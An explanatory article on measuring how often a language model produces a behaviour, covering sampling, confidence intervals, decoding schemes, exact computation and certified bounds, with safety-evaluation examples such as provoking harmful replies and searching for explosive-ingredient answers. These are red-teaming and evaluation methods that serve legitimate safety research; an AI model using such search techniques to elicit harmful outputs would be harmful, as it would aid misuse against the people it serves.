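# Estimating how often a language model will do something: sampled rollouts, exact computation and the uncertainty to report

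## What does it mean to say that a model does something with probability p?

A language model is a computer program that takes some text, the prompt, and produces one possible continuation. With the usual settings, the same prompt will often yield a different continuation the next time. People who test these models want to know how often the continuation has some property, for example how often the model refuses a request, reproduces a page of a novel, or deletes a file it should have left alone. Even tiny rates matter because, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out, deployed models process billions of queries a day while test sets hold hundreds or thousands, so a failure that never occurs in testing can still occur in use.

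Unlike most systems, a language model computes probabilities in normal operation, so how often it will do something has a definite answer, at least in principle.

### From tokens to events

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text generated so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A rule then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) calls this rule the decoding scheme. A random draw from these probabilities picks the next token, which is added to the text. The step repeats until the draw produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The finished text is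 called a completion.

All the randomness comes from sampling. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives the example of a text that so far ends in "Harry". The next word is sometimes "Potter" and sometimes "Truman", though the model does not change between runs.

A completion of m tokens, x₁ to xₘ, comes out only if every one of the m draws goes the right way, so its probability is a product:

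p(x₁…xₘ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(xₘ | prompt, x₁…xₘ₋₁)

The tokens aren't independent, but multiplying their probabilities is still valid because each probability is conditional on all the preceding text. The product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. A fifty-token passage in which every token has probability 0.9 comes out about once in 194 attempts.

Usually the interest is in some property that many completions share. Call a yes-or-no property of a completion an event. Two different completions can't both come out of the same run, so their probabilities simply add, and the event probability is

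P(event | prompt) = Σ p(x | prompt), summed over every completion x in which the event occurs.

*Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) uses this sum as a common form for questions as different as "will the sentence end within ten words?" and "will A come before B?". *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) writes the same quantity as an average in which each completion counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, weighted by the completion's probability. The two forms are equal, but the sum is a natural starting point for adding up the model's own probabilities, and the average for sampling completions and counting how often the event occurs.

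For example, suppose a toy model has the vocabulary a, b and c, every completion is two tokens long, and the event is "a appears". The first token is a with probability 0.1, b with 0.6 and c with 0.3. The second token is a with probability 0.2 after b and 0.05 after c.

| First token | Its probability | Chance that a has appeared by the end | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
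| b | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Total | | | 0.235 |

The event probability is 0.235. This differs from 5/9, the fraction of possible completions that contain an a, because the nine aren't equally likely.

The probability can depend heavily on how the event is defined. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 1 13B a stretch of *The Great Gatsby* and found that it would continue with the exact next words of the book with probability 0.1431, or about one run in seven. Including two other continuations that differ only slightly from the book raises the total to 0.3579. Anyone estimating how often the model reproduces the passage therefore has to decide first whether near misses count.

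### The decoding scheme is part of the question

The best-known setting in a decoding scheme is the temperature, T. The scheme divides every logit by T before turning the logits into probabilities, so each token's probability is proportional to exp(logit / T). At T = 1 the model's own distribution is unchanged. Lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and as T approaches 0 the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which gives greedy decoding. In the toy model, T = 0.5 cuts the chance that the text opens with "a" from 0.1 to about 0.022, and T = 2 raises it to about 0.19.

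Another common setting is top-k, which keeps the k tokens with the highest scores, sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 1, the first token in the toy model is always b. After b, the token a has probability 0.2, while b and c share the other 0.8, so at least one of them has probability 0.4 or more. Therefore a never appears, and an event that had probability 0.235 under another sampling scheme has probability zero under this one, even though the model and prompt are the same.

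Real models do this too. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia 12B the opening of a passage from its training data. Greedy decoding followed the passage for 36 tokens, then missed a token that the model ranked second and never returned to the passage. A test with greedy decoding would therefore have recorded that the model does not reproduce the text. With top-k at 40 and temperature 1, the model produced the whole remaining passage 16.2% of the time.

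Raising the temperature can make a model's behaviour vary more between runs without making unwanted behaviour more likely. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests through four small open models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests that did not get the same verdict (refused, partly answered, answered) from all five seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Yet the rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that the model gave more incoherent answers at that temperature, which is plausible but untested.

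Runs still differed slightly at temperature 0, as the 5.1% shows, although that setting should make them identical. Larsen attributes the remaining variation to rounding differences in the hardware and to noise in the judge model that assigned the verdicts.

The word "completion" is also too narrow for some tests. An agent is a model that can run commands and use other programs, and a single run alternates between the model's text and replies from outside. A rollout, in the general sense, is one complete run from a fixed start, whether a single completion or a long agent episode. The event probability of an agent rollout is still well defined, but the product now includes factors for the behaviour of the outside programs, which nobody can compute from the model. Anyone reporting a rate therefore has to specify the environment as well as the model, the prompt and the decoding scheme.

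The scheme can matter here as well. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the noise.

### What a count of rollouts gives

When the sum can't be computed, we can estimate the event's probability, p, by naive sampling, which means running the model n times from the same start and reporting the fraction of rollouts in which the event occurred. Each rollout is a yes-or-no trial, like the toss of a biased coin that lands heads with probability p. The fraction equals p on average, but the estimate from any particular experiment will be off by some amount.

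The standard error measures the typical size of that miss. It is the standard deviation that the reported fraction would have over many repetitions of the whole experiment, and for n independent rollouts it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 rollouts of the toy model that is

√(0.235 × 0.765 / 100) ≈ 0.042.

So an experimenter who sees 19 hits, or 28, has seen nothing unusual. With 10,000 rollouts the standard error falls to 0.0042. (In real use p is unknown, and the simplest remedy is to put the observed fraction in its place. That can go badly wrong when p is near 0 or 1.)

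A confidence interval turns this into a range, roughly the observed fraction plus or minus two standard errors. For 23 hits in 100, that gives about 0.15 to 0.31. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, trace the idea behind the "95%" attached to such a range to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who insisted that it describes a long series of intervals rather than any single one. If intervals are computed repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them will on average contain the true value. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* likewise warns against reading a 95% interval as a 95% chance that the truth lies inside.

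We can see why with the toy model, because we know the true probability is 0.235. An unlucky experimenter who gets 15 hits in 100 will report a range of about 0.08 to 0.22. This range doesn't contain the true value, so it would be wrong to say that it has a 95% chance of doing so. The experimenter can claim to have used a method that seldom misses the true value, but only if the method's assumptions hold. For rare events, the share of the rough recipe's ranges that contain the true value is often well below 95%.

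### One prompt, many prompts, many uses

"How often does the model do X?" can mean at least three things, and published figures don't always make clear which.

The probability p may mean the rate on one prompt, as defined above. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability of a query.

It may mean the average of that rate over a population of prompts, such as all the medical questions that users send. The average doesn't show how the rate varies between prompts, so a hundred prompts with a rate of 1% each have the same average as ninety-nine prompts at zero and one that triggers the event every time. A developer would want to treat those cases very differently, and Jones and colleagues therefore also track the share of queries whose rate exceeds a threshold. The average also depends on the population chosen. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards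 institute, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on the wider universe of similar questions, and the two require different calculations of uncertainty.

The question may instead be how likely the event is to happen at least once in many uses. For n independent runs of one prompt, that probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten runs of the toy model produce at least one a with probability 1 − 0.765¹⁰, or about 0.93. If the runs use different prompts with rates p₁ to pₙ, the probability is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

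If a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers per day is 1. The chance of at least one is about 63%, because some days will have two or more and others none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly equates this chance with n × p, the number of queries times the probability per query, which is 1. That product is a good approximation only when it is small.

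In the same paper, Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when they took a single greedy completion of each. When they drew 10,000 completions of each at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The second figure is a share of requests, not the rate at which the model answers harmfully. A request with a one in ten thousand probability of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of counting towards it. The decoding scheme also changed, so the gap isn't purely an effect of sampling more often. The comparison does show that many of these requests have a probability of a harmful answer above zero, which a single greedy completion can't reveal.

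The formula for the chance of at least one event gives the wrong answer when p is an average over prompts whose rates differ. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If every task had that same rate, the agent would solve about 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and about 0.5% on all five. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, and further attempts change little for either kind.

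### Exact values, bounds and estimates

Some of these probabilities are exact, like the toy model's 0.235. An exact value is calculated without sampling, by adding the model's own probabilities for every completion that counts as the event. This takes little compute for a single known text, and Cooper and colleagues got their 0.1431 from one pass through the model. It is usually infeasible for a broad event, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10²²⁵ different fifty-token texts.

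Computing part of the sum gives a deterministic bound. Suppose someone examines only the toy completions that begin with a or b. These contribute 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.22 to the event's probability, so the true value is at least 0.22. The unexamined completions, which begin with c, have a total probability of 0.3, so the true value is at most 0.52. This range is wider than the interval from 100 rollouts, but unlike a confidence interval, it is certain to contain the true value.

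A sampled estimate is the fraction of sampled rollouts in which the event occurs, and it needs a standard error or an interval beside it. Anyone who can run the model and recognise the event can produce this estimate, even for an agent whose environment is a black box. Sampling works poorly for rare events because, as Dorman and colleagues note, the estimate will almost certainly be zero when the event's probability is small enough.

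Whether a probability can be computed exactly or has to be estimated by sampling often depends on the event. Jones and colleagues wanted to know how likely a model was to give useful instructions for making a dangerous substance. The probability of one particular sentence containing the instructions can be computed in a single pass, but the model can convey the same thing in other words, so that probability may be far from the rate they cared about. Sampling whole answers and checking each for a telling keyword comes closer but takes much more computation. For most of their experiments, they chose quantities they could compute directly, which gave them precise answers to a somewhat different question.

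## When can the probability be computed exactly?

How long an exact calculation takes depends on how many forward passes it needs. A forward pass is one run of the network over a piece of text. Some events need only one pass, but others that sound hardly more complicated would take centuries to compute.

### Events that need one pass

The events that need the least computation concern only the next token, for example "the reply begins with Yes". One pass over the prompt gives the probability of every possible next token. If several tokens satisfy the event, we add their probabilities. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) computes the probability of the answer "red" this way, adding the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a space in front.

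A fixed continuation of many tokens also takes one pass. This is less obvious, because generating fifty tokens takes fifty passes: the model can't start on the tenth token until the ninth exists. But if we already know the text, we can feed in the prompt and the continuation together, and the model computes a next-token distribution at every position in parallel. At each position we pick out the probability of the token that actually comes next, and then we multiply these probabilities. The technique is known as teacher forcing. (Programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, because a long product of small numbers loses precision.)

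After the forward pass, we apply the decoding scheme to the scores and then read off the probabilities. Under top-k sampling, a continuation has probability exactly zero if any of its tokens falls outside the top k at its position.

Cooper and colleagues used this method, with top-k at 40, to compute the 0.1431 they reported for the *Gatsby* passage, so that figure needs no confidence interval. Estimating it from 10,000 sampled completions would give a standard error of about 0.0035, which is too large to pin down the third decimal place.

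The method is also fast. In an earlier study, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) scored 10,000 sequences of 100 tokens with the small model Pythia 1B in about two and a half minutes on four graphics processors. That speed let them score passages starting every ten characters throughout a book, or about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They did this for 200 books and 14 models.

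An exact probability applies only to the input that the model received, and even a small difference in the input can change it. Many models should receive a special token at the start of every text, but Pythia's software doesn't add it by default. Cooper and colleagues added the token when they repeated a test by Hayes and colleagues on the Enron dataset, and the highest extraction rate for Pythia 1B rose from 5.27% to 5.52%.

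### Events several tokens ahead

Most questions do not specify the whole text. Boyd and colleagues sort questions about the future of a sequence into five types and work out how the amount of computation needed for an exact answer grows for each type. This amount is roughly the number of next-token distributions that the model has to compute. V is the size of the vocabulary, and K is the number of tokens we look ahead.

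| Question | Example | Cost grows like |
|---|---|---|
| What comes next? | The next token is "no" | 1 |
| What comes K steps from now? | The fourth token is "no" | V^(K−1) |
| When does a first occur? | "No" appears first at the fourth token | (V−1)^(K−1) |
| Does a come before b? | "Yes" appears before "no" | at most (V−2)^K for the first K steps |
| How often does a occur in K steps? | Exactly n of the next K tokens are "no" | C(K, n) × (V−1)^(K−n) |

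The second row shows where the trouble starts. The model gives a probability for the fourth token only once the first three are fixed. To find the overall probability that the fourth token is "no", we have to go through every possible three-token opening, multiply its probability by the probability of "no" after it, and add up the results:

P(x₄ = "no") = Σ P(x₁, x₂, x₃) × P("no" | x₁, x₂, x₃).

With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token openings. A machine that computes 10,000 next-token distributions per second would take five seconds to answer the same question about the second token, three days for the third, and about 400 years for the fourth. Boyd and colleagues computed exact values at K = 4, but for models with vocabularies of 29 to 98 symbols, where there are fewer than a million openings.

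Answering a question about the first occurrence takes slightly less computation, because we can drop an opening as soon as "no" has appeared in it. In the toy model of the previous section, we needed the distribution at the start, after b and after c, but never after a. The reduction is negligible with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

With "yes before no", there is also no fixed step by which either word must appear, so the full sum has infinitely many terms. Stopping after K steps gives only a lower bound on the probability.

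The computation needed for an exact probability depends on how many times the token must occur. If all four of the next tokens must be "no", there is only one such sequence, and teacher forcing scores it in one pass. If exactly one of the four must be "no", there are four places for it and 49,999³ ways to fill the rest, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ sequences.

A restrictive decoding scheme can make some of these questions feasible to answer exactly. With top-k sampling at k = 40, every token outside the top 40 at each step has probability zero, so only 40³ = 64,000 openings matter for the fourth token, and the same machine can process them in under seven seconds. But this helps for only a few more tokens. By the tenth token there are 40⁹ openings, about 2.6 × 10¹⁴, which is more than there were at the fourth token with the full vocabulary.

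Older sequence models avoid this explosion. In a first-order Markov chain, the next token depends only on the current token, so all openings that end in the same token have the same distribution over what follows, and we can add their probabilities together. A program keeps V running totals, one for each possible current token, and updates them at every step with a V × V table of transition probabilities. This takes about K × V² multiplications, or 10¹⁰ for V = 50,000 and K = 4, which a modern processor can do in seconds.

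This shortcut fails for a language model because the next token depends on all the preceding text. "The judge sentenced him" and "The dog followed him" both end in "him", but different words are likely to come next, so we can't merge the two. A model with a limited context window is technically a Markov chain of order m, where m is the length of the window in tokens, but m is too large for this to help. Boyd and colleagues give the amount of computation for such a chain as about (K−1) × V^(m+1), and m is now in the thousands.

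They also cite a proof that questions of this kind are NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all of them would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. The proof concerns the worst case. A particular model may put nearly all its probability on a few openings, and summing over those is then enough to confine the answer to a narrow range.

### One string, many token sequences

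So far an event has been a set of token sequences, but people usually care about text, and different token sequences can produce the same text. Llama 2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, splits the word "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but the model could also produce the same word as "Tok", "en" and "s". Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count 52 ways to split this word into tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary, and more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split the abstract of their paper, *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*

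The probability of a string is therefore itself a sum:

P(string) = Σ P(v), over every token sequence v that spells the string.

Teacher forcing normally scores only one term, the canonical tokenization, which is the split that the tokenizer produces. The 0.1431 for the *Gatsby* passage is therefore the probability of one token sequence and a lower bound on the probability of the text.

Geh and colleagues prove that computing the full sum over a string's tokenizations is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula with yes-or-no variables. They start from such a formula and construct a string and a language model so that the choice of tokens stands for the values of the variables. We can then calculate how many assignments satisfy the formula from the total probability of the string. Even deciding whether some tokenization has a probability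 above a given threshold is NP-complete. Again, this is a worst case with a model built for the purpose, and we can still compute the sum for a short word with 52 tokenizations by adding them all up.

In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated how much the canonical tokenization misses in GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM. They tested Wikipedia articles, tweets, news, speeches, computer code and text in several languages. Using the estimated sum over all tokenizations instead of the canonical one alone usually changed the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the text's probability) by less than 0.5%, and by 2% at most.

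These percentages apply to the logarithm of the probability, so a small gap can mean a large difference in the probability itself. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the gap was 0.0050 bits per character, which adds up to one bit over 200 characters, or a factor of two in the probability. For GPT-2 on transcribed White House speeches, the gap was 0.0204 bits per character, or a factor of about 17 over the same length. For BLOOM on French, it was 0.0008, or about 12%. Someone comparing two models' average scores can ignore the gap, but it may matter to someone quoting the probability of a particular paragraph.

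The gap varies across the text. In the Wikipedia articles, the sampling procedure that Chirkova and colleagues used gave the canonical split more than 99.9% of the probability for 90% of the word-sized blocks, but less than half for 0.7% of them, including "temnospondyls". Geh and colleagues found a more extreme case, "Hypnopaturist", for which the canonical tokenization had 0.0004 of the string's total probability and another split had 0.9948. Scoring only the canonical tokens would understate that word's probability by a factor of about 2,500.

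For most of the strings they tried, though, Geh and colleagues found the total practically equal to the canonical probability. Both groups used importance sampling, which draws tokenizations from a related distribution and reweights them. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, report that this method often significantly underestimates the total, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger than measured. They still agree that the canonical tokenization is a reasonable approximation in practice. I see no reason to doubt this for ordinary prose, but I would check rare technical terms separately.

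The same problem arises when someone samples a completion and later wants its probability. Geh and colleagues found that longer generated texts are more likely to contain a non-canonical split, and that these splits occur mostly in code and in languages other than English. It is safer to save the tokens than only the text, because tokenizing the text again can produce a different sequence from the one the model generated.

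### Exact answers to a different question

Because next-token probabilities take little compute to obtain, evaluators often phrase questions so that the next token seems to give the answer. A typical test asks a multiple-choice question and compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the start of the reply. This works only if the reply starts with one of these letters and that letter is the model's answer.

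Suppose a model starts its reply with "A" with probability 0.02, with "B" with probability 0.01, and with "The" with probability 0.97. Many evaluators rescale the letter probabilities to sum to 1, and would report 67% for A. But if 10% of the replies that start with "The" go on to give A as the answer and the rest give B, the model answers A with probability 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.1, or about 12%. The 67% is correct only for the 3% of replies that start with a letter.

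Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to respond to requests like an assistant, give different results on the two measures. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the written answers and concluded that the first token "heavily misrepresents the text output". The first-token measure was also more sensitive to the format of the prompt. The paper warns particularly about sensitive topics, where a model may well refuse and never give a letter. Earlier work cited in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) found that the two measures disagreed more than 60% of the time on one dataset of subjective questions.

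A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), perturbed the questions and found written answers more robust than first-token answers. The two were about equally robust when the first token matched the written answer, but among the models tested this was true only of Mistral. The match depends on the model and the prompt, so an evaluator who wants to use first tokens can generate a few hundred full replies and check how often the two agree.

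The first token can also be almost certain and still provide little information about whether the solution will be correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) studied how models begin their solutions to school mathematics problems. Gemma4-31B-it, an instruction-tuned model, gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 3 in 10 million. Yet it solved nearly as many problems when forced to start with one of the less likely tokens. The first token mattered more for the version without instruction tuning, whose accuracy fell from 70.0% with the most likely token to 55.3% with the twentieth. For both versions, the exact probability of the first token would be a poor guide to the probability of a correct solution.

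Models that write out their reasoning before answering make the difficulty worse. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that first-token probabilities don't measure the probability of the answer line such a model eventually writes, whether or not one rescales them. The quantity we want is a sum over everything the model might think first. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes it as

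P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z), over every reasoning text z,

where x is the question and y the answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 10⁴⁵⁰⁵ possible reasoning texts of a thousand tokens, so nobody is going to compute this exactly.

We can force a single-pass answer by inserting an empty reasoning section and reading the next token. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) does this with two reasoning models to predict from the first token whether a reply will be boilerplate. This method gives the probability of an answer when the model hasn't reasoned, and *Variational Reasoning* explicitly distinguishes that probability from the sum above. It may still be good enough for sorting replies.

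One part of the sum does remain cheap. Once a particular reasoning text is fixed, the answer that follows is a fixed continuation, and we can score it in one pass. So we can sample n reasoning texts from the model, compute the probability of the answer after each, and average:

estimate = (1/n) × [P(y | x, z₁) + … + P(y | x, zₙ)].

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) builds on averages of this kind to favour answers that many different lines of reasoning support. Such an average is still a sampled estimate and needs an interval, but it is never noisier than counting answers. If the answer has probability 0.9 after half the reasoning texts and 0.1 after the other half, the event probability is 0.5. With 100 rollouts, counting yes-or-no outcomes gives a standard error of 0.05, while averaging the computed probabilities gives 0.04. The advantage disappears when the reasoning has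 settled the answer, because each computed probability is then close to 0 or 1.

The same formula applies partway through the reasoning. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the probability of each answer after the first k reasoning tokens as a sum over all the ways the reasoning could continue, and tracks how that probability changes as k grows. Until the reasoning ends, the sum covers an enormous number of continuations.

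### What access an exact calculation needs

Anyone who can download a model's weights can run every feasible calculation above, because they have the full list of scores at every position. Commercial interfaces usually provide fewer of these scores.

*Do Stop Me Now* reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, with their log probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, reports the same for GPT-4o but lists Gemini Flash 2.0 among the models that did not offer the feature, along with Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. The papers disagree on Gemini, perhaps because they used different interfaces or the service changed. Access varied between vendors in 2025, and both papers describe models that vendors have since replaced. To find out what an interface returns in late 2026, an evaluator has to check the vendor's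 documentation for the specific model.

A list of the 20 most likely tokens is enough for some purposes. *MORABLES* consistently found the letters of its multiple-choice answers in GPT-4o's top 20. If a token isn't on the list, its probability is at most that of the twentieth. But the list isn't enough to compute probabilities under top-k sampling with k = 40, or to convert them exactly to another temperature, because both need scores for missing tokens. Scoring a fixed continuation is harder, because the interface must either return probabilities for text the user supplies or let the user enter the reply one token at a time and query each step. In the second case, each token of the continuation must also be on the list returned at its step.

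The probabilities may also be unstable. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes asking ChatGPT five times, in the same words, to grade a piece of research. In one run the token for three stars had a probability of 90%, and in the next it had 82%. The replies in those two runs opened with slightly different text, which could alone explain the change, but the probabilities sometimes differed even between runs with identical replies. A probability read from a commercial interface can therefore change from one query to the next, and repeating the query a few times shows by how much.

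## What can be learned by computing only part of the probability exactly?

For most events, the exact sum has too many terms to compute. But models spread their probability very unevenly, and a few hundred completions may hold most of it. We can add those up exactly, then either estimate the remainder by sampling or treat it as unknown, which gives bounds that are certain to contain the true value.

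### Growing a tree of prefixes

The possible replies to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty reply, each branch adds one token, and each node is a prefix, the beginning of a possible reply. A node's probability is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it. One forward pass at a node gives the probabilities of all its children, which add up to the node's own probability. The probabilities of the leaves therefore add up to 1, however far we have grown the tree.

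At some leaves the event has already occurred, and at others it can no longer occur. The remaining leaves are unresolved, because the reply could still go either way. This gives two bounds:

lower bound = total probability of the leaves where the event has occurred

upper bound = lower bound + total probability of the unresolved leaves

In the toy model from the first section, the tokens are a, b and c, every completion has two tokens, and the event is "a appears". Three forward passes are enough to work out everything:

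| Forward passes so far | Event has occurred | Event can't occur | Unresolved | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Root | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Root, b | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.3 | 0.22 to 0.52 |
| Root, b, c | 0.235 | 0.765 | 0 | 0.235 exactly |

The order matters. If we had expanded c before b, the bounds after two passes would have been 0.115 and 0.715.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that always expands the most probable unresolved leaf. The user sets a tolerance ε, and the program stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above ε, or when it has used up its budget of forward passes. The paper proves that no other order reaches a given tolerance in fewer passes, as long as each pass expands one prefix. The proof uses the fact that a prefix is always at least as probable as any longer sequence that starts with it. Any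 method has to expand every incomplete prefix whose probability is above ε, and this program expands only those.

The tolerance limits the probability of each leaf, but many small leaves can add up to a large total. In the paper's worked example, a model answers a request to list files with a shell command, and the command must contain nothing dangerous. With a tolerance of 0.08, the program stops after eight passes. No unresolved leaf has a probability above 0.06, but their probabilities add up to 0.33, so the probability of a safe command is between 0.58 and 0.91.

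The rule also isn't always the fastest way to narrow the bounds. Suppose one unresolved prefix has probability 0.5 and leads to long replies, while another has probability 0.4 and is certain to end at the next token. Expanding the second would narrow the bounds by 0.4 immediately, but the rule expands the first.

Some events can't be undone by later tokens. For example, once a forbidden word appears in a reply, every continuation contains it. The program can classify a whole branch as soon as the word appears, as we did when the toy completion began with "a". In the shell example, this saves three passes and lowers the upper bound from 0.91 to 0.83.

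### How tight the bounds are

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the first, the model could leak a real email address from the Enron corpus. In the second, it continued C or C++ code from just before a line that a benchmark had marked as insecure, and in the third, it finished a sentence that invited a toxic ending. Each task had 300 prompts, each with a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) designed to provoke a violation. An automatic detector decided whether a reply violated the requirement. For the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, the results were:

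| Task | Longest reply | Tolerance | Mean forward passes per prompt | Mean gap between the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16 tokens | 0.01 | 16 | 0.004 |
| Code | 32 tokens | 0.001 | 1,131 | 0.25 |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 0.001 | 560 | 0.22 |

For the email addresses, this gives an almost exact answer, because the replies are short and the model puts most of its probability on a few addresses. With 32 tokens of code or prose, the model can continue in many more ways, and a quarter of the probability remains unresolved after about a thousand passes.

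More computation narrows the gap between the bounds slowly. On toxicity, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the mean number of passes from 82 to 4,068 and reduced the gap from 0.268 to 0.178. Ordinary sampling is about as precise with that many passes, which can generate 127 replies of 32 tokens and give a 95% confidence interval at most about 0.17 wide. A tolerance of 0.001 needs roughly 560 passes. Sampling would produce only 17 replies with that many, and the interval could be up to 0.47 wide, so the bounds are usually the better choice there.

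A more restrictive decoding scheme narrows the gap far more. Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-4B with temperature 0.7, top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.8. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The mean gap fell to 0.011 for code and 0.036 for toxicity, with about 300 passes per prompt. These bounds apply only to that decoding scheme. An evaluator who knows the settings a model will be used with can get much tighter bounds by computing them for those settings.

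Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the model violates the requirement more than 10% of the time. In their main comparison with sampling, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky on toxicity as a "sampling verifier" did. This verifier samples replies and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones it has seen, so the figure doesn't compare BEAVER with counting how often violations occur. The verifier's bounds are also certain, but they tighten very slowly because any one complete reply has a tiny probability. BEAVER can rule out a whole branch at the first toxic prefix, which probably explains much of its lead on this task.

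For Gemma-3-12B, the sampling verifier proved that 52 of the 300 prompts were risky, and BEAVER proved that 281 were. However, BEAVER's bounds imply that the model's average violation rate on these prompts was at least 68%. The sampling verifier's budget of 2,500 passes per prompt is enough for 78 full-length replies, and someone could easily tell a rate of 68% from one of 10% by counting the toxic replies, though without the certainty that BEAVER provides.

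The bounds are certain only if the probabilities used to calculate them are accurate. Wadhwa and colleagues found that two runs with the same settings disagreed on 3 to 6 of 300 verdicts because the software serving the model returned slightly different probabilities. The bounds are also calculated as if the detector's verdicts were correct and any reply that reaches the length limit were complete.

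Long replies are the main obstacle to getting useful bounds. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step, even its most likely reply has a probability below 0.001 after 66 tokens. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would therefore stop before classifying any complete 100-token reply. The bounds would then be 0 and 1, unless the detector could classify some replies before they were complete.

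Researchers in formal verification would describe the same tree as a Markov chain whose states are prefixes. Each state contains all the text so far, so the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current state. A probabilistic model checker, a program that computes how likely such a chain is to reach a given set of states, can then calculate the probability of the event. But the number of prefixes still grows exponentially with the length of the reply, so the full chain is usually too large to build.

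Dropping unlikely tokens and rescaling the probabilities of the others makes the chain smaller. The result is exact for a decoding scheme that drops the same tokens, but it gives no guarantee for any other scheme. BEAVER also drops unlikely tokens but adds their probability to the upper bound, so its bounds remain valid for the full model.

### Proving that a rare event is possible

A lower bound needs only some of the completions in which the event occurs, so we can search for them any way we like. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, guide the search with the model's internal activations. They take 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to a prompt, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a "harmful direction". Their program then expands prefixes that are probable and close to this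 direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful replies and the bound is lower, but it is still valid because it adds up only exact probabilities.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a reply counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With temperature 1 and top-k at 10, a search that used about 1,000 tokens proved that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful replies and gave a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.052. Even when the two results are combined, the upper limit is more than 100,000 times the lower limit.

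For Microsoft's Phi-4, on a differently worded request for the same ingredients, the corresponding lower bound was 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴. At a billion queries a day, an event with that probability would occur about once in 120 years. The true probability may be much higher. The result is useful for showing that the model can produce such a reply, but it's a poor basis for estimating how often it will.

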